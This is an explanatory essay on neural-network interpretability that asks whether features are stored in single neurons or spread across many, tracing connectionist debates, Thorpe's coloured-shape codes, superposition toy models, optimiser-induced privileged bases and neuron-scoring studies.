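# Are the features inside deep networks stored in single neurons or spread across many, and how does the answer change the search for them?

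## What does it mean for a feature to be stored in one neuron or in many?

An artificial neural network is a long calculation whose constants are set by training rather than by a programmer. Language models and image classifiers are neural networks, and nobody decides in advance what the numbers inside them should stand for. Interpretability is the research field that tries to work this out afterwards. One of its oldest problems is whether a feature, such as the presence of a dog in a picture or the fact that a sentence is in French, is stored in one neuron or only as a pattern across many. Researchers who expect single neurons to store features can inspect them one by one, but those who expect patterns need another way to find them.

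Each layer of a network takes a list of numbers and computes a new list from it. The layers between the input and the output are the hidden layers, and each number in a hidden layer's list comes from one neuron. The neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation, and the activations of the whole layer for one input make up the activation vector. A layer of 1,000 neurons thus turns each input into a point in a space with 1,000 axes, one per neuron, which together are called the neuron basis.

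Transformers, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, have a more particular layout. They split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector for each token, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this vector as a plain sum: the token's initial vector plus everything that the blocks so far have added. Attention blocks move information between tokens. MLP blocks work on one token at a time, in two steps:

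a = σ(W₁h + b₁), then h + W₂a + b₂.

Here h is the residual stream, σ is the nonlinear function, the W's are tables of weights and the b's are constants. Each entry of a is the activation of one neuron in the block, and a usually has several times as many entries as h. The second step adds the neurons' combined effect back to the residual stream.

Researchers do not usually count the entries of the residual stream as neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why with a thought experiment about word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at a network's input. If we multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix M and have the next weights undo this with M⁻¹, the model behaves exactly as before, but every coordinate now means something different. The original coordinates were therefore not special. This does not work inside an MLP block, because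 σ acts on each coordinate separately. Such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning that its architecture singles out the neuron axes. This encourages features to line up with neurons but does not guarantee that they will.

A feature has a local code if one neuron represents it, and a non-local, or distributed, code if a pattern over several neurons does. The simplest such pattern is a direction, which is a fixed weighting of the layer's neurons, such as 0.6 times one neuron plus 0.8 times another. A single neuron is also a direction, with all the weight on that neuron.

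### What counts as a feature

Researchers have no agreed definition of a feature, and the choice of definition affects whether a feature counts as stored in one neuron or many. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) defines a feature as a human-interpretable property of the input that the model encodes in its activations. For the token "dog", these might include "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". This definition is convenient because researchers can list features beforehand and then look for them, but what they find depends on the concepts they already know. A comment under the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a hypothetical researcher who knows little thermodynamics and studies a direction that tracks entropy. Its activation rises with temperature and also when two gases mix, so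 the researcher concludes that the direction combines unrelated things, while a physicist would see one feature.

One could leave humans out of the definition and count any function of the input as a feature. That is too broad, because whatever a neuron computes is a function of the input, so every neuron would hold a feature of its own and local codes would exist by definition. Elhage and colleagues also object that this definition doesn't separate "cat" and "car", which look like features, from "cat plus car", which looks like a mixture of two. They prefer to define a feature as any property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admit that this is slightly circular. Their definition also makes every feature local in some imaginable network, so a non-local code becomes a sign that the actual network is too small.

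A feature can also be defined by its role in the network's computation. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, a 2024 survey, describes a feature as a unit of data that is useful for later computations. It may be part of an intermediate step or of an output the network is preparing, such as "open mouth", and need not describe the input. For Barez and colleagues, a feature must also predict the presence of a concept, and changing the feature must change the behaviour associated with that concept.

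Part of the confusion comes from using the word "feature" for two things. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) borrows a distinction from the philosophy of mind between the content of a representation (a curve, the Golden Gate Bridge, positive sentiment) and its vehicle, the internal item that carries the content. Whether a code is local depends on how the two match up, so the question has no answer until someone specifies the content.

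### Thorpe's coloured shapes

In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe devised a small example that makes these differences visible. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, an informal note, took it up again for artificial networks. Suppose a layer must represent sixteen objects, made from four colours and four shapes, with neurons that are either on (1) or off (0). Thorpe's local code gives every object its own neuron, sixteen in all:

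| Object | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neurons 5–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| green square | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | all 0 |
| green circle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | all 0 |
| red square | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | all 0 |
| red circle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | all 0 |

This is very flexible, although it looks wasteful. The layer can represent any set of objects at once, and a neuron in the next layer can use a weighted sum to pick out any set, such as black circles and white triangles but not black triangles or white circles.

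It also shows that whether a feature looks local or spread out depends on how we define a feature. Someone who starts from human concepts will look for "red" and find it spread over the four neurons for red objects. A probe (a classifier trained to predict a labelled property from activation vectors) would detect red without error. Olah still thinks it is wrong to say this layer has a "red" feature, because its features are whole objects, each represented by its own neuron.

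The semi-local code has a neuron for each colour and each shape, eight in all:

| Object | Green | Red | Black | White | Square | Circle | Triangle | Star |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| green square | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| green circle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| red square | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| red circle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Now "red" has its own neuron, and "red square" is stored in two. But the active neurons no longer always show which color belongs to which shape. A red square shown with a green circle activates the same four neurons as a red circle with a green square.

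Thorpe's semi-distributed code also keeps colour apart from shape, but lets the colours share neurons among themselves, and likewise the shapes. In Olah's account neurons A and B together mean green, and D and E together mean square. One way to fill in the rest takes six neurons:

| Colour | A | B | C | Shape | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| green | 1 | 1 | 0 | square | 1 | 1 | 0 |
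| red | 1 | 0 | 1 | circle | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| black | 0 | 1 | 1 | triangle | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| white | 1 | 1 | 1 | star | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Neuron A alone doesn't identify the colour, since it is on for green, red and white. The weighted sum A + B − C is 2 for green, 1 for white and 0 for red and black, so a threshold of 1.5 isolates green. This code saves neurons, but green and red together switch on A, B and C, which is the pattern for white. It therefore works only if colours rarely occur together.

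The highly distributed code goes down to four neurons, whose sixteen on-off patterns are just enough for sixteen objects. In one possible assignment, each digit gives the state of one neuron:

| | Square | Circle | Triangle | Star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| green | 0110 | 0011 | 1100 | 1001 |
| red | 1011 | 1110 | 0001 | 0100 |
| black | 1101 | 1000 | 0111 | 0010 |
| white | 0000 | 0101 | 1010 | 1111 |

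Every neuron here is on for exactly two of the four objects in each row and each column. Any weighted sum of the neurons therefore has the same average over green objects as over the others, so no threshold on that sum can separate green objects from the rest. Each object still has its own pattern of active neurons, so the colour can be recovered, but only with a nonlinear calculation.

### Composition and superposition

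Olah argues that these four codes differ in two separate respects, composition and superposition, rather than along a single scale from "local" to "distributed". The semi-local code is distributed by composition, because an object consists of independent features, each with its own neuron. The highly distributed code has no separate features for colour and shape. It uses superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so that sixteen unrelated items share four neurons. The semi-distributed code uses both, with eight features on six neurons.

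The two strategies draw on the same limited set of activation patterns. Four on-off neurons have 2⁴ = 16 patterns. They can represent four yes-or-no features that occur in every combination, or sixteen items that occur one at a time, but not sixteen features that combine freely, which would take 2¹⁶ patterns. A network can compromise between the two strategies when most combinations never occur, because the unused patterns can then represent more features. This counting argument doesn't show whether training pushes real networks towards such compromises.

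"Superposition" had a broader meaning in older texts, which can mislead readers now. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) quote a 1990 definition by the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, which calls a representation superpositional if the vector for "A and B" is the sum of the vectors for A and for B. The semi-local code meets this definition even when it doesn't store more features than it has neurons.

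### One neuron for many features, many neurons for one feature

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gives the classic definition of a distributed representation, in which a pattern over many units represents each entity and each unit helps represent many entities. People still tend to infer one of these claims from the other, although an example with two neurons is enough to show that one can be true without the other.

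A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is polysemantic. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2025) mentions the well-known case of neurons in vision models that respond both to cats and to the fronts of cars. Suppose one such neuron's activation goes up for cats and down for cars, which is possible with nonlinear functions that allow negative activations. The neuron then represents two features, but each feature is still stored in that neuron alone.

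For the reverse case, let a layer with ReLU track the sentiment of a review as a number s between −1 and 1. A ReLU neuron cannot output negative numbers, so neuron 1 carries s when it is positive and neuron 2 carries −s when s is negative. Neither responds to anything except sentiment, but recovering s takes both: subtract neuron 2 from neuron 1. (Anyone who counts praise and complaint as two features will see two local codes here. The definition matters again.)

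| Activations of (neuron 1, neuron 2) | Does a neuron serve several features? | Does a feature need several neurons? |
|---|---|---|
| cat (1, 0); rain (0, 1) | no | no |
| cat (1, 0); car (−1, 0) | yes | no |
| sentiment (s, 0) if s > 0, otherwise (0, −s) | no | yes |
| cat (1, 1); car (1, −1) | yes | yes |

The bottom row satisfies both halves of the 1986 definition without any superposition. In Elhage and colleagues' exact test, the feature directions are the columns of a matrix W, and there is superposition if WᵀW has no inverse, which happens when one direction is a weighted sum of others. The bottom row's directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are independent. They are at an angle to the neuron axes, and turning the coordinate system by 45 degrees would give each its own axis. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of several ways neurons can be polysemantic even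 though the layer has room for every feature. The cat-and-car neuron in the second row does involve superposition, since one direction is minus the other, yet no feature there uses more than one neuron. A polysemantic neuron on its own is therefore weak evidence about how the layer stores its features.

### Degrees of locality

Most conceivable codes use more than one neuron but not all of them. Elhage and colleagues call a representation basis-aligned if every feature direction has a single nonzero weight, and partially basis-aligned if every direction has nonzero weights on only a few neurons. A feature that uses three of 10,000 neurons is not strictly local, but it is much closer to a local code than one that uses 5,000.

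Neuroscientists more often call a code sparse when few neurons are active at any one time, which is different from each feature involving few neurons. One neuron in sixteen is active in Thorpe's local code, two in eight in the semi-local code, and half on average in the highly distributed one. In the semi-distributed table above, three quarters of the neurons are active on average, although no colour or shape involves more than three neurons.

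Whether a feature counts as local or distributed also depends on the scale of the description. Hinton and colleagues expected distributed patterns to occur within specialised modules, and called their scheme "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". Similarly, a feature can be confined to one layer of a transformer but spread across many neurons within that layer.

The more neurons a feature can use, the more candidates a search has to consider. A layer of 10,000 neurons has 10,000 candidates if each feature is stored in one neuron, about 50 million if a feature can use two, and about 167 billion if it can use three. Reing and colleagues point out that if any group of neurons could carry a feature, the number of candidates grows exponentially with the size of the layer. The search must also determine how much weight to give each neuron in a group.

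## Why did interpretability researchers come to assume that features are non-local?

Psychologists were debating whether information is represented by single units or by patterns across many units long before large language models existed. In the 1980s the connectionists, a group of psychologists and computer scientists, used small neural networks to model memory, language and perception. Their central work was *Parallel Distributed Processing*, a two-volume collection that David Rumelhart, James McClelland and others published in 1986. In one chapter, Geoffrey Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart gave the classic definition of a distributed representation and explained why such representations would be useful to a network.

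### The connectionist case for patterns

One reason was that a layer can represent more items if each item is spread across several neurons. Twenty on-off neurons can represent twenty items if each neuron stands for one item, but 1,140 if each item is represented by a different set of three active neurons. This is because there are 1,140 ways to choose three neurons from twenty.

Representing each concept as a pattern across several neurons also helps a network to generalise. Hinton and his co-authors gave the example of a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions, which should make it more likely to predict that gorillas do too. Suppose neurons 1, 2 and 3 represent chimpanzees, and neurons 1, 2 and 4 represent gorillas. Training that strengthens the connections from neurons 1, 2 and 3 to a "likes onions" output also raises that output for gorillas, by two thirds as much, although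 the training data contained nothing about gorillas and onions. If each animal had only its own neuron, training on chimpanzees would not change the output for gorillas.

The connectionists also considered damage, since brains keep working as cells die. Destroying one neuron in the layer of twenty erases an item if the code is local. When every item uses three neurons, the loss affects 171 items, but each keeps two of its neurons and still has a pattern no other item shares.

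As Barez and colleagues recount, Hinton showed in 1986 that a network could learn distributed representations in which single neurons still encoded interpretable features. He trained the network on the family trees of an English and an Italian family, and some neurons came to indicate a person's nationality or generation. The network represented each person as a pattern over several neurons, but its code for generation was close to local.

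Paul Smolensky, another contributor to the 1986 volumes, treated whole patterns of activity as the natural units for describing concepts. A purely linear network can be described equally well with patterns or neurons as coordinates, but he noted that nonlinear units break this equivalence. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, trace the idea that concepts need not line up with neurons to Smolensky.

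### The localist reply

Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, became a leading defender of the opposite view, that brains and networks may well represent a familiar word, face or object with its own unit. Psychologists call such codes localist. *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (Gale, Martin and Bowers, 2018) presents several of the arguments for them.

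Patterns let a few neurons represent many items, but items that appear together can be confused, as they can in Thorpe's semi-distributed code. Two of the 1,140 items can together switch on six neurons, and those same six neurons could represent any of ten pairs of items. Psychologists call this the superposition catastrophe, using "superposition" in its older sense. Bowers and his co-workers found that networks learned local codes when they had to keep several items active at once, and argued that some neurons in the cortex are highly selective for the same reason.

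Overlap can also harm learning. The connections that extend a fact about chimpanzees to gorillas do so even when the fact is true only of chimpanzees, and new learning can overwrite old. Gale and colleagues cite one account in which neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, are highly selective because this allows fast learning without overwriting what was learned before.

It is also not clear that distributed codes tolerate damage better than local ones. Gale and colleagues consider dropout, a training technique that switches off a random share of a layer's neurons, in this case 20%. A fully distributed code loses a fifth of its information every time, while a local code loses a given item completely 20% of the time and otherwise keeps it intact. A duplicate neuron would reduce the risk of losing the item to 4% if the losses are independent, but duplicates use up the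 neurons that a distributed code would save.

Localists could also point to real brains. Neuroscientists recording from single cells in human patients found one that responded selectively to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. Gale and colleagues concede that this evidence is limited, because the patient saw only about 100 images and a later estimate was that between 50 and 150 others would also have activated the cell. The test could therefore show that the cell was very selective, but not that it stood for one person.

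Bowers set out his position in *Psychological Review* in 2009, and David Plaut and McClelland answered in the same journal in 2010. They objected that his account of distributed codes was too narrow, since such codes can include very selective neurons. They also thought localists had a more basic problem in specifying which entities get a unit. For example, a grandmother might have one unit, or her face and voice might each have their own. Bowers replied that the recordings still fitted localist models better than the distributed models that connectionists actually built. Part of this dispute was about definitions, and it is hard to see how more recordings could have settled it.

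A code's advantages are only a reason to expect a trained network to use it. We have to examine the network's neurons to find out which code it uses. Gale and colleagues complain that psychologists believed in distributed codes so firmly that few of them ever examined the neurons.

### From word vectors to polysemantic neurons

Researchers who looked inside networks often started with the whole layer. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) describes attempts since the late 1980s to extract rules from recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. These researchers thought that distributed codes let a network represent more concepts than it had hidden units but made each unit unreadable, so they might have to analyse the entire activation vector. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman analysed entire vectors using principal component analysis, which finds the directions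 along which the vectors vary most.

Word vectors later popularized the idea of meaningful directions. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported that simple arithmetic on word vectors could complete analogies. The vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", ends up near the vector for "queen", as if a fixed direction represented gender. This is good evidence that some directions are meaningful, but it isn't evidence against meaningful neurons. The coordinates of word vectors are arbitrary, as the thought experiment by Elhage and colleagues showed, so we shouldn't expect single coordinates to mean anything. In layers that do have neurons, each neuron is itself a direction and could be one of the meaningful ones.

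Many researchers who studied image models in the 2010s began with single neurons. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, connect this with the neuron doctrine, the principle in neuroscience that individual neurons are the structural and functional units of the nervous system. The approach had some success in recurrent language models, for example, where researchers found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and the length of a line. But researchers also kept finding polysemantic neurons, such as the cat-and-car neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1. Sharkey and colleagues see these neurons as support for the older theory that representations need not align with neurons.

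### The neuron scores of 2023

In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of what activates each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. The researchers then had a model predict each neuron's activations from the explanation alone, and scored the explanation by how well the predictions matched the real activations. The average score was only 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data. Scores were lower in deeper layers. OpenAI found that just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, scored at least 0.8, which means that, according to GPT-4, the explanation covers most of what strongly activates the neuron.

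A low score may reflect a poor explanation rather than a neuron that mixes unrelated concepts. GPT-4's explanations were worse than people's, which also scored poorly. OpenAI added that a neuron might represent many concepts, or a single one that humans don't understand or have no word for. High scores are not very reliable either. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), an audit of the method, found the explanations far from faithful even for the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 rated as well explained.

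Five months later Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, reported scores from a human judge. They worked at Anthropic with a very small transformer, which had one layer and 512 neurons. They had also trained a sparse autoencoder on that layer, a small network that learns a dictionary of directions from which it can rebuild the activation vectors. The judge, one of the authors, scored neurons and dictionary entries without knowing which was which. He first formed an interpretation of the unit and then rated it:

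| What the judge rated | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| Fit with the tokens that activate the unit strongly | 0–5 |
| Fit with the next tokens that the unit makes more likely | 0–3 |
| If some of those next tokens don't fit, a clear gap in effect size between them and the ones that do | 0–1 |
| Specificity of the interpretation | 0–3 |

The maximum is 14 rather than 15, because the one-point question doesn't apply to a unit with full marks on the question before it. Bricken and colleagues "very subjectively" considered a unit quite interpretable if it scored above 8. The median dictionary entry scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, which means the judge could not form a hypothesis about it.

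The test was strict because the judge saw examples from eleven evenly spaced intervals between zero and each unit's maximum activation. Many neurons seem to respond to one thing if researchers check only their strongest activations, but respond to other things at lower levels. Sampling the whole range makes sense if weak activations matter to the output, but it could lower the score of a neuron with a clear meaning at high activation and noise below it. The sample was also small, with 412 intervals from 162 neurons and dictionary entries, and one person gave all the scores.

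Automated tests also found dictionary entries easier to interpret than neurons, though one showed a much narrower gap. In that test, a language model read an explanation of a unit and had to predict which tokens the unit would make more likely. It was right 74% of the time for dictionary entries and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. The difference also appeared in a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a new edition of a 2024 study of that model, compared 50 random neurons with 50 random dictionary entries by hand. The neurons were significantly harder to interpret and typically responded in several unrelated contexts.

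### A working hypothesis and its consequences

By the middle of the 2020s, interpretability researchers assumed by default that features were non-local. Arora and colleagues write that it is "generally believed" that single neurons are too hard to interpret to serve as the units of analysis. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, call it widely understood that neurons in MLP blocks are polysemantic. Both papers dispute the belief they describe. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026), a philosophy paper, accepts the non-local view as more plausible and describes features as "complex patterns of many neurons firing in concert".

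No one has proved that training must spread features across many neurons. Researchers came to believe that it does because most neurons looked unreadable to the people and models who scored them, and the superposition hypothesis would explain why. Other explanations are possible. Bricken and colleagues trained some networks in which neurons usually fired alone, which should rule out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. Sharkey and colleagues, whose review collects the views of researchers from many institutions, consider it unclear whether the superposition hypothesis is "fundamentally valid or merely pragmatically useful".

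It was still reasonable in 2023 to assume that features are non-local. Bowers's complaint about psychologists who never looked at single units doesn't apply to researchers who had just scored 307,200 of them. Researchers who wanted to understand a language model but couldn't interpret the typical neuron had good reason to try other units.

Assuming that features are non-local changed the order of the work, because researchers now had to train a probe or a dictionary before they could study the network itself. To train a probe, they had to choose a concept in advance and collect labelled examples. Many probing studies appeared between 2016 and 2019, and some still looked for individual neurons. In 2019, Fahim Dalvi and colleagues used a probe's weights to pick out the neurons that encoded a concept. Training a dictionary requires no labels but a great deal of computation. For their 512 neurons,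 Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with up to 131,072 entries, using 8 billion activation vectors. They estimated that a dictionary with 100 entries per neuron would need about 20 billion parameters for a single layer of 10,000 neurons, and thought that training dictionaries for a large model might take more computation than training the model.

Using a dictionary also makes the evidence harder to interpret, because a pattern in the dictionary may come from the network or from the way researchers trained the dictionary. In a comment published with *Towards Monosemanticity*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda reported that 92% of the entries in a dictionary he had trained on a similar model were spread densely over the neurons. This result fits the assumption that features are non-local, but a method that searches for arbitrary directions would not particularly favor single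 neurons.

Many later studies used neurons only as a baseline, and sometimes the baseline wasn't made of neurons. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier work on circuits, the sets of units behind a particular behaviour, had compared dictionaries with the coordinates of the MLP block's output. By that point the block's second weight matrix has mixed the neurons together, and the output space has no privileged basis. The poor results for these coordinates were therefore little evidence about neurons.

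## What would push a trained network towards or away from single-neuron codes?

The coordinates of an MLP block's output are a poor stand-in for neurons because nothing in the architecture distinguishes them from any other set of axes. A few lines of algebra show this, and also show where in a transformer we should expect local codes.

### Which axes the architecture singles out

The thought experiment about word embeddings applies to any space that a network writes to and reads from only through matrices. If one part writes h = Ax and a later part computes Bh, we can replace A with RA and B with BR⁻¹ for any rotation R, and the later part still computes BR⁻¹Rh = Bh. Both networks have the same loss, so the loss cannot favour the one whose single coordinates are meaningful.

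A nonlinearity between the two steps breaks this symmetry. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees first, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. The rotation therefore changes what the network computes. We can still reorder the neurons, or double a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones, without changing the network's output, but these changes only reorder or rescale the axes.

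Transformers contain both spaces with a privileged basis and spaces without one. Blocks read the residual stream through matrices and add their results back to it. Most recent models first rescale the vector with RMSNorm, which divides it by the root mean square of its coordinates. Rotation preserves a vector's length, so rotating before or after this step gives the same result. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, shows that if we multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by a rotation R, we can compensate by multiplying every matrix that reads from it by the inverse of R. The residual stream thus has no privileged basis, and neither does an MLP block's output, W₂a, which is added directly to it. Only the activations between the block's two matrices have one.

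### How the optimiser can favour an axis

The symmetry argument is about finished networks, but training might still reach some of them more easily than others. Plain gradient descent has no such bias, because if we rotate the starting weights, the whole training path rotates with them. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, scales the step for each weight by the typical size of that weight's gradients. On the first update, every weight with a nonzero gradient therefore moves by the same amount. A gradient of (0.8, 0.6) produces a step along (1, 1), but in rotated coordinates where the same gradient is (1, 0), the step is along the gradient. Adam's direction therefore depends on the choice of axes.

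*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) demonstrated this in attention heads, whose query and key weights affect the attention scores only through their product. Singh trained copies of a transformer that differed only by a rotation inside each head. The copies stayed equivalent under gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam. By the end of training with Adam, the products of their query and key weights differed by 56%. The experiment did not test whether features had moved onto the axes.

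The residual stream shows a similar effect. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) confirmed that the stream's coordinates are not arbitrary in trained models. They tentatively attributed this to Adam after ruling out layer normalisation and the limited precision of computer arithmetic. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* supports this explanation with a direct test, in which a 12-million-parameter model trained on simple stories had no privileged basis in its residual stream when plain stochastic gradient descent was used instead of Adam.

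These studies, however, mostly measure a few coordinates with extremely large values. *From Attention to Activation* uses kurtosis, a measure of how heavily outliers dominate, which is 3 for a normal distribution. The kurtosis of the hidden states was 1,657 in ordinary models and fell to 3.1 after the researchers changed the attention function and rotated the gradients inside Adam. A coordinate can have outliers without representing anything interpretable, so these results are only weak evidence for local codes in the residual stream.

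### Five features in two dimensions

A privileged basis favours features that line up with neurons, but they cannot all do so if there are more features than neurons. Elhage and colleagues built their toy model of superposition to study what happens when room is short. The model squeezes a list x of n features into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to recover the list:

h = Wx, then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

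Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i, and each entry of WᵀW is the dot product of two directions. If all the directions are perpendicular and have length 1, which is possible for at most m features, multiplying x by WᵀW leaves it unchanged.

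Take five equally important features and two dimensions, and arrange the directions as a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. The cosine of 72 degrees is 0.31 and the cosine of 144 degrees is −0.81, so each feature overlaps slightly with its two neighbours and strongly, but negatively, with the other two. With b = 0 and every active feature equal to 1, the model computes:

| Active features | WᵀWx | Output after ReLU |
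|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 1, 0.31, 0, 0, 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.50, −1.62, −0.50 | 1.31, 1.31, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, 0, 0 |

When only feature 1 is active, ReLU removes the two large errors and leaves two small ones. When features 1 and 3 are active together, the strongest output is for feature 2, which is inactive.

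We can compare the pentagon with the alternatives by their average squared error when exactly one feature is active, with a random value between 0 and 1. A model that gives two features a dimension each and always outputs zero for the other three has an average error of 0.2, compared with 0.064 for the pentagon. Adding a bias of −0.1 reduces the pentagon's error to 0.029, because it removes more error from the unwanted overlaps than it adds to the active feature's output. Without ReLU, the pentagon would have an error of 0.5, because the negative overlaps would add to the error too. This is why Elhage and colleagues find that a linear model never gains from representing more features than it has dimensions.

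Whether the pentagon is worth its failures depends on how often features coincide:

| Chance that a given feature is active | None active | One active | Two or more active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 16% | 81% |
| 5% | 77% | 20% | 2% |
| 1% | 95% | 5% | 0.1% |

If all the features become ten times rarer, the benefit of representing each one falls about tenfold, but the chance that two given features coincide falls a hundredfold. Interference between rare features therefore does little harm compared with the benefit of representing them. With each feature active 5% of the time, Elhage and colleagues obtained a regular pentagon from training, with a slight negative bias.

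In another run the features differed in importance. When all of them were always active, the model gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it represented four features in two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions, and at 90% it represented all five. The transitions were sharp, and a feature's direction usually had either full length or almost zero length. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found the same split in toy models with 1,000 features, where more frequent features tended to be represented. The degree of superposition also changed with weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks weights.

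Whether features share space depends on how often they occur together. When Elhage and colleagues made some features coincide often, training tended to give those features perpendicular directions and let features that rarely occurred together overlap instead. Bowers and his co-workers had similarly found that networks developed local codes when they had to keep several items active at once.

### How much room high dimensions provide

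Two dimensions leave little room for separate directions, but real layers have thousands of dimensions. Two random directions in a space of d dimensions have a typical cosine of about 1/√d, because their dot product adds up d terms of size about 1/d with random signs, which mostly cancel out. In 4,096 dimensions the typical cosine is 1/64, or about 0.016, compared with 0.31 for neighbours in the pentagon.

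A 4,096-dimensional space has room for only 4,096 exactly perpendicular directions, but it can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular. A standard probability argument shows that d dimensions can hold at least e^(dε²/4) directions whose pairwise cosines all lie between −ε and ε. For ε = 0.1, this bound is about 28,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions and about 780 million in 8,192. The bound grows exponentially with the dimension, which makes superposition seem to have almost no downside.

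But a layer can't use all of these directions at once. If 100 features are active with strength 1, their small overlaps with some other, inactive feature typically add up to 10/64, or 0.16. With 1,000 active features the sum is about 0.5, and it becomes hard to tell whether the other feature is present. The limit therefore depends on how many features are active together. Olah notes that if this number stays fixed, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. But if each feature is active with a fixed probability, adding features also adds interference. Elhage and colleagues use results from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, to show that the number of features can then grow only in proportion to the number of neurons. This limit rises steeply as features become rarer. By their formula, it is between six and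 seven times higher for features active once in 1,000 inputs than for features active once in 100.

### Adding neurons to the toy model

The toy model described so far has no neurons in its hidden space, because h = Wx involves no nonlinearity. Rotating the whole pentagon by any angle leaves WᵀW unchanged, so the output doesn't change either. The model resembles the residual stream more than the inside of an MLP block, and we can't use it alone to determine whether features line up with neurons.

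Elhage and colleagues therefore tried a version with ReLU in the hidden layer as well. Many neurons now represented a single feature each, at least when features were common, and more became polysemantic as features got rarer. But copying features doesn't require a hidden nonlinearity, and training produced models that bypassed it, for example with a positive bias that kept the neurons in the range where ReLU leaves its input unchanged.

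A better test uses a task that needs the nonlinearity. The researchers trained networks to compute the absolute values of 100 features with only 40 neurons. The straightforward method uses two neurons per feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and so can handle only 20 features. When features were active at least 30% of the time, every neuron served one feature and the network dropped the less important features. At 10% activity a few neurons became slightly polysemantic, and at 0.1% all of them were highly polysemantic. Between these extremes, the same layer contained both single-feature and polysemantic neurons, and the single-feature neurons tended to serve the most important features.

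Many of the polysemantic neurons had one feature with a large weight and others with small weights. Such a neuron's strongest activations come almost entirely from one feature, while its weaker activations come from a mix of features. This could explain why some neurons in language models seem to have one meaning only at their strongest activations.

In the version of these networks that copied features, a feature in superposition typically used a small set of neurons rather than the whole layer, which is closer to a local code than "superposition" implies. Elhage and colleagues could also remove superposition from the toy models by penalizing the sum of the absolute activations. This raised the loss because the network had to give up the less important features.

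### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A shortage of room is not the only thing that can make neurons polysemantic. Some computations mix features even when there are plenty of neurons. Suppose a layer has to multiply two numbers x and y. ReLU neurons can't multiply directly, but they can use the identity

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

and approximate each square with a few straight pieces. Every neuron then responds to x + y or to x − y. A researcher who varies x and y separately will see neurons that respond to both, although the layer has only two quantities to represent. (One could reply that x + y is the real feature, which brings back the problem of definition.) Rare features may also end up at an angle to the neuron axes simply because little pushes them back. Sharing neurons causes errors mainly when two features coincide, and if that almost never happens, the incentive to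 separate them can be smaller than the random noise in training.

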